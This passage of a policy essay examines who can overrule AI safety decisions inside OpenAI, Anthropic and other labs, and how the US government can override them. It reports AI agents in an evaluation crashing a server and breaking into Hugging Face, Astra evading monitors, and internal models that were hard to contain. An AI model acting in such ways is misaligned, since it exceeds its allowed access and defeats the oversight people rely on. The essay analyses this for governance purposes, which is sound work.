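| Official who agrees to 80 per cent of wrong orders | 4 | 80 |
| Three officials in turn, each agreeing to 30 per cent | 3.3 | 74 |
| One official who agrees to 30 per cent | 1.5 | 45 |
| One independent official who agrees to 5 per cent | 0.25 | 10 |

These totals assume that all 40 decisions are dangerous. If only ten were, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 40 per cent with the leader alone and about 2.5 per cent with the leader and an independent official.

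They also assume that the risk stays the same each time, which is doubtful. A leader who meets a strict official early on can appoint a more obliging one for later decisions. People also check less carefully when nothing has gone wrong. In children's wards described in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, the required second check had become "performative at best". One nurse explained why she did not repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An official who has approved 30 harmless requests may treat the next one the same way, even if it is dangerous.

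## Who has the final word on safety inside AI companies

At OpenAI, the chief executive can approve a model that the company's safety reviewers have advised against. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with one other officer. Both companies' boards can intervene, though on different terms. Most of the rules come from policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board

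OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, covers dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of threat, also needs them during development.

OpenAI staff test each new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a second report describes the safeguards, and the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards insufficient. Under OpenAI's framework, the group should keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

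The recommendation then goes to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without hearing from the group, which cannot "filibuster". He appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The group therefore only advises, much like the officials who join a president's launch conference, and Altman could overrule it without dismissing anyone.

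The board has more power and can reverse the chief executive's decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can review those decisions and require safety measures, up to halting a release. Since October 2025 OpenAI has been a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this restructuring on 20 conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, thinks the most important condition is that directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety.

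OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has already used its power to delay releases. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. He said its requests for more data had held up other models and that nobody had pushed back. He did not explain publicly which models these were or what was wrong with them. Still, as evidence that someone other than the chief executive can hold up a release, his testimony is better than any policy document.

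The coalition doubts that the committee is equipped for a harder case. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to oversee the company. In September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation later appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, so the committee now has a second member who is not a director of the company.

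As with releases, the advisory group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive decides. In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European law, and California can penalise the company for breaking it. But the newer document refers readers back to the older framework for how OpenAI decides on releases. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the newer document, and the safety committee sees important changes "for oversight", which is less than a right to approve them.

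### The finding on Astra

In August 2026, tests by OpenAI's evaluators suggested that a new model, Astra, might be able to find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. That would make it the first OpenAI model to reach Critical, the framework's most serious level.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
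| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI took the finding seriously. It announced its doubts in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after forming them, without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. The training pause was partly a response to a separate incident in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to research.

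The announcements don't say who made each decision. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have given advice and Altman or his designee would have decided. There is no public evidence of an override, but outsiders can't tell whether the group wanted a longer pause or whether the board committee took part.

The framework also included little about the safeguards Astra needed. OpenAI had planned to update it before any model became Critical, but had not done so by the time Astra reached that level. The company was therefore working out what safeguards to require while deciding whether Astra's were good enough.

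OpenAI did have evidence for its decision to release Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. The release may well have been reasonable, but the framework did not require anyone outside management to agree that it was.

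On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions there over a weekend.

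Not For Private Gain, which bases this account on public disclosures, does not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, the committee's power to overrule Altman was irrelevant, because people much lower in the company let the evaluation continue and the committee could not stop a danger that nobody had reported to it.

### Anthropic's two decision makers

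Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Its experts assess the dangers of its models and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for training or release that follow from it.

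Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to require both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to agree, since the officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model. But the policy does not explain what happens if they disagree, or who appoints and dismisses the officer. The chief executive could presumably replace the officer unless another company rule prevents it. In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, to the post. A founder is harder to push out than an ordinary employee, but also has more to gain from the company's commercial success.

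The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. Anthropic set up the Trust to represent the public's interests alongside those of its shareholders. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 post, reproduces the company's description of five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would elect a majority of the board within four years. Trustees choose their own successors, so the chief executive cannot replace one who disagrees with him. Their main power is over who sits on the board, and changing the board is too slow to stop a particular training run.

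The policy gives the board and the Trust a veto in one situation. Both must approve the Risk Report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that the model adds little danger because other companies' models pose the same risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these reports let the company signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed.

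The veto applies to an argument that a company in a race will be strongly tempted to use. But the executives approve the report's text, so they strongly influence whether the argument counts as major. If they conclude that the model is safe enough in its own right, the board and the Trust have no vote.

According to Anthropic's record of changes to the policy, the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot block anything. They receive the report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may arrive after the company has acted.

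Much depends on who interprets the evidence, because a leader who can treat an unclear result as a pass may never need to override anybody. In February 2026, Anthropic was finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI, with a similar doubt about Astra, began applying stricter controls at once. The difference had little practical effect here, because Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which covered much of what the threshold would have required.

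Two weeks after that determination, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version makes such a commitment only for certain situations, such as when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who did not want the company "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

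The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This makes the policy harder to rewrite than OpenAI's, which the chief executive can change on the advisory group's recommendation. But the Trust cannot veto changes, even though the policy gives it a vote on the competition argument. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, and most of the later changes were small.

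### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

On paper, Google DeepMind's safety framework is closer to a rule of concurrence. The February 2025 version allowed the general release of a model that had reached a dangerous capability level only after a corporate governance body found the safety case adequate. When tests gave an early warning, internal councils would review and approve a response plan. But the framework did not specify how these councils vote, or whether Google's leadership could overrule them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version that covers more kinds of risk, and the company updated it again in April 2026.

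Meta's framework of February 2025 was more explicit about leaving the decision to management. Researchers and reviewers would assess the remaining risk, and a leadership team would then approve the model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI proposed making named "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers, but gave none of them a veto over a release. At both companies, an evaluator who found a serious risk would have to persuade management to act on it.

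### The GPT-4 test in India

Written approval rules failed in 2022, when Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. Late that year, Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test involved GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had mixed in results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

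Microsoft did not ask the board for approval in this case, so there was no decision to override. Microsoft already had access to the model, so the rule worked only if the company chose to follow it. In the nuclear system, by contrast, crews cannot launch without codes that someone else has to send them.

OpenAI's directors did not hear about the test from Altman. In *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about him, the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey writes that an employee told one director about it in a corridor, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. She also reports that Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, a director, could find approval for only one.

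OpenAI's current framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, so it would cover a test like this one if OpenAI ran it. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say on whether the framework applies, one of the few questions it can settle itself. But the framework binds only OpenAI, so a partner with its own copy of a model could still test that model without asking.

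### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had clear legal authority to do so, because OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had a duty to the mission, not to investors.

The decision lasted less than a week. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to join him. By 22 November he had agreed to return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, including Toner, left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed.

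The evidence only partly supports the common description of this as a fight over safety. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The case is therefore weak evidence about how a company would treat an adverse safety finding. It is much better evidence about removal power, because it shows that a board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive and still lose if the staff and the main investor side with him.

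Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Two months later, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, with Altman among its first members. Shortly before, two leaders of its team for aligning very powerful AI had left and the company had disbanded the team. Carrier Management (2024) quoted a comment that the new arrangement "should help streamline product development while maintaining accountability". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, an April 2025 article, reports that by September 2024 Altman was no longer on the committee and Kolter was its chair.

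This change matters more than the board's new members. The directors of 2023 could dismiss Altman but had no established way to delay a particular model's release. The committee can delay a release while leaving him in his job, which gives employees and investors far less reason to revolt. Its two formal delays caused no public crisis. It is less certain that the committee could hold out against Altman over a model worth billions of dollars, because most of its known requests have been for more time or information.

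### Staff departures and doubts in 2026

If safety reviewers can only advise, their influence depends partly on their standing in the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the specialists still had strong leaders, who all reported to the head of safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems, had announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack.

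By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit as well. According to Digital Market Reports, he called the company's safety culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The August pauses support OpenAI's reply, at least in part. But Robinson had seen how the company wrote up its safety findings, and his criticism is about how people treat a colleague who brings bad news, which a published framework can't show.

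In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

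Anthropic's point shows a weakness in any rule that applies mainly to releases, because a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research has still decided to proceed. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. However, Kolter's known delays all involved models being prepared for release.

Employees have no formal vote on safety decisions, but they can influence them by threatening to resign together. OpenAI's staff reversed a board decision this way in 2023, and a similar threat could probably stop a training run. Employees who resign one at a time have much less leverage, and each departure leaves fewer critics inside the company to advise against the next model.

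### The case for leaving the decision to executives

The companies seldom argue at length for giving executives the last word, but their policies and statements suggest several reasons. One is accountability, since if a single person decides, the board knows whom to question and, if necessary, dismiss. A committee with a veto can spread the blame until nobody feels responsible. This is a reasonable argument for telling the board who made a decision, but it is less convincing to the public when a company announces a release as important as Astra's without saying who approved it.

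Executives can also act quickly, while a safety group with a right to "filibuster" could block a release by not finishing its review. But speed matters most when someone needs to stop a model. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A decision to start a training run can usually wait a few days, although longer delays are expensive and may let a competitor catch up.

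Safety staff also make mistakes. Their tests can be subjective, as Anthropic admitted about Opus 4.6, and a group with a veto might refuse harmless models, just as a second approver might block a justified nuclear launch. Safety staff can also be too relaxed, like the OpenAI responders who let the June evaluation continue. But executives rely on the same tests, usually know less about them, and have a stronger financial interest in a favourable result. The mistakes of safety staff are a better reason to have someone check their work than to let a chief executive disregard it.

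The strongest reason to give the chief executive the final word is probably competition. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. A chief executive has to weigh this, but a specialist who judges one model at a time may not. But every leading company can make the same argument at once, and each can then release a model it would have held back if the others had done the same. Anthropic seems to recognise this danger, since this is the only argument for which its policy requires the approval of the board and the Trust.

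## How a government sponsor could overrule an AI project's safety authority

A company's safety policy binds only the company. A government that funds, commands or buys from an AI project has its own ways to overrule the project's safety authority. The United States government could give direct orders if the project belonged to a federal agency, control who sees the evidence, dismiss officials who refuse, withhold money and contracts, compel a company to supply it, or restrict exports. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened most of these measures against Anthropic. In February it demanded that the company allow more uses of its models, and in June it forced the company to withdraw two models.

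### Direct orders and secrecy

If a centralised AI project were part of a federal department, the president might be able to overrule its safety reviewers by giving an order. This would depend largely on whom Congress had put in charge of the decision. If the law gave it to the head of the department, the president could tell that person to reject the reviewers' advice. If the law gave it to a safety board or a named officer, the president might not be able to decide in their place. Chief Justice William Howard Taft left this possibility open in *Myers v. United States* in 1926. He thought Congress might assign some duties so specifically to one officer that the president could not revise a particular decision, but that the president could still dismiss the officer for making it.

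Truman overruled his scientific advisers on the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a committee chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against a crash programme to build one, and in January 1950 Truman told the commission to go ahead. He could do this without dismissing anyone because the committee could only advise.

Agencies may also obey a presidential order long before a court decides whether it is lawful. On 27 February 2026, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies began to comply the same day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, formally an independent agency, turned down a request to use Anthropic's model Claude because its use was "strictly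 prohibited". Judge Rita Lin ruled six months later that the government's campaign was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but a ruling that slow would come far too late to stop a training run.

A president can also keep reviewers from seeing the evidence. The executive branch decides who may read classified information, and judges rarely interfere with its decisions on security clearances. If the government classified an AI project's test results, it could sideline a reviewer by revoking his clearance, without dismissing him or changing any safety rule. The Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954, partly because of his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

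There is no public example of a government sponsor overruling an AI project's safety authority, though secrecy would make one hard to discover. The Trump administration keeps some of its AI rules secret. In early August, it reportedly finished a framework for reviewing the most advanced models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

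Congress can demand documents only if it knows there is something to ask for. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, therefore recommends stronger protection for staff who report dangers. A 2013 whistleblower law covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger". She would extend it to anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. An engineer with a worrying but ambiguous test result could probably meet her standard but not the existing one.

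### Dismissing a nuclear safety regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the kind of power that an AI safety authority would need, because nobody may build or run a civilian reactor in the United States without its approval. Congress gave it five members with staggered five-year terms and let the president remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

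Trump began to reduce this independence in February 2025 with the executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It required independent agencies to send major draft rules to the White House for review, and it bound their staff to the president's and attorney general's reading of the law. In May a second order directed the nuclear commission to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. It also required the commission to reconsider its model of radiation risk, which assumes that even a very small dose does some harm.

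On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term ran until 2029. Hanson said Trump had given no cause. Democrats had held three of the five seats, and the dismissal left the commission evenly split.

There is no public evidence that Trump dismissed Hanson over a particular reactor, so the dismissal was not an override of a safety decision. It may have had a wider effect than an override would, because the remaining commissioners had to decide every later case knowing that they could be fired too. The May order may matter even more, because if a president can get the safety standards relaxed, reviewers can approve a project in good faith without being overruled.

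When Trump dismissed Hanson, the law still seemed to forbid it. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had upheld an identically worded protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled whatever remained of that decision by six votes to three. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because their service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities.

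Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to a single president, and that officials who exercise it act on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them at will. The trade commission makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies for penalties, and Roberts counted all of these as executive power. The nuclear commission has very similar powers to make rules, issue licences and impose penalties. The Court did not rule on Hanson, but under its reasoning his dismissal was almost certainly lawful.

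Congress could still give members of an AI safety board fixed terms, but the president could now dismiss them before those terms ended. Roberts cited James Madison's plan for a Treasury official who would serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President". If Congress added protection from dismissal, courts would probably strike down the protection and leave the board's powers in place, as the Supreme Court has done with other agencies.

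The ruling left some exceptions open, but none fits a board that can stop a training run. Officials who only investigate and inform may not be exercising executive power, so Congress could perhaps protect a board that tested models and published the results. If Congress then let the board block a model, its members would probably lose that protection. The Federal Reserve may be an exception because it follows the tradition of the country's early national banks, a history an AI board does not share. On the same day, in another opinion by Roberts, the Court did not let Trump fire a member of the Federal Reserve's board, according to the National Constitution Center. The Court also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court.

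In the 1790s the vice president and the chief justice sat on a commission that dealt with the national debt. Roberts wrote that the president could not have removed them from their main offices but could still "oust them from service within the Executive Branch itself". A president might therefore be able to take the vice president off an AI safety board, or perhaps out of a statutory role in nuclear launches. This weakens some reformers' proposal to have the vice president approve a nuclear launch because the president cannot fire him. The remark does not settle the question, because the Court did not have to decide it.

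Roberts argued that presidential control lets voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". This is a reasonable objection to powerful, unelected officials whom nobody can remove. But it assumes that voters can correct a mistake at the next election, which they could not do if a reckless training run caused irreversible harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, said the decision would upset agencies that Congress had created to rely on nonpartisan expertise. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the newspaper that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for ordinary civil servants. A president might therefore claim the power to dismiss the engineers who test a model as well as the board that reviews their results.

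Dismissing a safety board would not always let a project proceed, however. If the law forbade any large training run without the board's consent, a president who dismissed the board would need the Senate to confirm new members, and until then the board might have too few members to approve anything. In October 1973, Nixon could turn at once to the next official in line, but the law on temporary appointments generally does not let a president fill seats on an independent board that way. If the law instead let projects go ahead unless the board objected, they could proceed as soon as the president dismissed its members.

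### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The president cannot dismiss a private company's safety staff, but he can stop the government from buying its products. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not safe for either purpose. The company thought Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic was in effect the safety authority for its own model on these two uses.

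Only a contract limited how the department could use Claude. Once the department had a copy, Anthropic could not see how officials used it, change it or shut it down. The department could therefore have used Claude for surveillance just by breaking the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, later accused the company of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". By his account, Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called to ask for permission in real time. That would have been a concurrence rule with a private company as the second official. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control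 over operations beyond its terms of use.

The department reasonably argued that elected leaders should decide how the military fights, and Amodei publicly agreed that private companies should not make military decisions. But a supplier that refuses to sell a product for one purpose does not take over those decisions, as long as the buyer can use another supplier. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei on 24 February 2026 that the department had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

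Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump issued his order to the federal agencies, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Anthropic sued, and two courts ruled on different parts of the government's actions against it.

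| Measure | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Illegal retaliation (district court, 27 August) |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Illegal, because no statute allowed it (district court, 27 August) |
| Formal label as a supply chain risk under a military procurement law | Illegal (district court, 27 August) |
| Exclusion of Claude from the department's systems under a 2018 supply chain law | Legal, by two votes to one (D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September) |

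Judge Lin found that the procurement law was about adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that the government had no real basis for expecting sabotage from Anthropic. The government had not acted as if it expected sabotage either. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal label, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract that "we are very close here". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal.

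The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. Earlier in the case, it had compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The industry association CCIA complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of a supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain.

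Together, the rulings let a government sponsor drop a company that insists on safety limits, but make it harder to punish the company elsewhere. The department never got Claude on its own terms, so it did not strictly override Anthropic, but it could turn to a competitor. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. A sponsor that can switch companies has much the same advantage as a president who can keep replacing officials until one agrees.

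Merging the companies would remove this advantage but might create a worse problem. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a single project would be less independent of the government than several competing ones. Its checks and balances would also be easier to reverse, because they would depend on policy rather than on the project's need to survive against competitors. A refusal by the only project would matter much more than Anthropic's did, but the project's director would probably be less free to refuse.

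Inside a government project, a sponsor could also cut the reviewers' budget. Congress decides how much agencies may spend, and a 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold the money. But Trump's February 2025 order lets the White House budget director adjust, within the law, how independent agencies divide their funds among activities. Taking staff and computing power away from reviewers would help a president most if the project could proceed without their approval, since otherwise the cuts would only delay the project.

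### The Defense Production Act

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. This Korean War law lets the president make companies accept contracts that are "necessary and appropriate to promote the national defense". Using it against Anthropic would have come closest to a true override, because the company would have had to supply its model for uses it considered unsafe. Judge Lin noted that the threat was hard to reconcile with the supply chain label, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security while the label treated it as a danger.

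It is uncertain whether the threat would have worked. Regulations under the Act allow a company to reject an order for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that it had never offered Claude for autonomous weapons, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same model with two clauses removed from the terms. The government's argument seems stronger for a model the department already had than for one Anthropic would have to retrain.

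Hastings-Woodhouse describes a more ambitious use of the Act, which also lets the president control how scarce materials and services are distributed. The president could reserve so much computing power for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This could centralise AI development without nationalising any company. Safety committees at the companies would keep their formal powers but have no new frontier models to review. She adds that the plan's feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. The Supreme Court's ruling against Truman's seizure of the steel mills suggests that a president would take a serious legal risk by going beyond what the Act clearly allows.

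### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A sponsor can also stop a model that a company has judged safe enough to release. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it gave any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

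Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Amazon and other companies had warned that users could get around the models' safeguards. The worry was that people could then use the models to find and exploit security flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic said that it, the American and British governments and outside testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether its concern was justified.

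The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters of this kind, often to stop an American chip company from selling to a particular customer in China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter was also legally new in two other ways. The department treated a model as a controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets by training it. The department also treated online access to a model as an export, although it had advised companies since 2009 that using cloud software from abroad was not one. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over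 remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not need another agency's agreement for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick's authority was closer to the president's sole launch authority than to a rule requiring a second person to agree, although a court could have struck the order down later.

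The government lifted the controls before that happened. On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department ended the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. According to DW, Anthropic was to cooperate with the government on an AI protocol.

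By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) saw this as a sign that Anthropic was not a special case. The system is officially voluntary, and Just Security argues that an executive order could not have made licensing compulsory without statutory support. But after the June letter, a company had good reason to agree to a request that it could legally refuse.

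Stopping a model is usually less dangerous than releasing one by mistake, and the June order interrupted access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, but a sponsor could use the same power to weaken safety. A president who can shut down a company's best product with one letter can offer to withdraw the letter if the company drops a limit he dislikes. Some observers suspected the June order was connected to the dispute over military use, but there is no public proof that the government made such an offer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the arrangement as "arbitrary" licensing after the fact. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by statute.

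### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals for such a statute, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The regulator would therefore work for the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss.

| Proposal | What it would add | What would let a dangerous model through |
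|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator fails to block it |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | The regulator fails to block it |

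After *Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the regulator as well, even if Congress gave the post a fixed term, because blocking a model is an executive power. Whether he could make the regulator's decision himself is less certain, for the reason Taft gave in 1926. He might not need to, because a new regulator could make the decision he wanted.

The MONITOR Act would make it hardest for a president to get a dangerous model released, because someone would have to approve the release. Under the other two proposals, he would only need the regulator to do nothing. But the difference may be small in practice, because a president can often fill a single post with an acting official much faster than he can fill a board, and that official could sign the approval. The MONITOR Act would also make it easier for him to hold back a safe model, since the regulator could withhold approval.

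Some parts of the proposals would not depend on the president's appointees. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, so courts could order a company to pay damages even if the regulator had allowed the model. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, and a president cannot dismiss a state's attorney general. State laws would help less if the federal government ran the project itself, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations.

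## Where the nuclear comparison fits an AI project and where it does not

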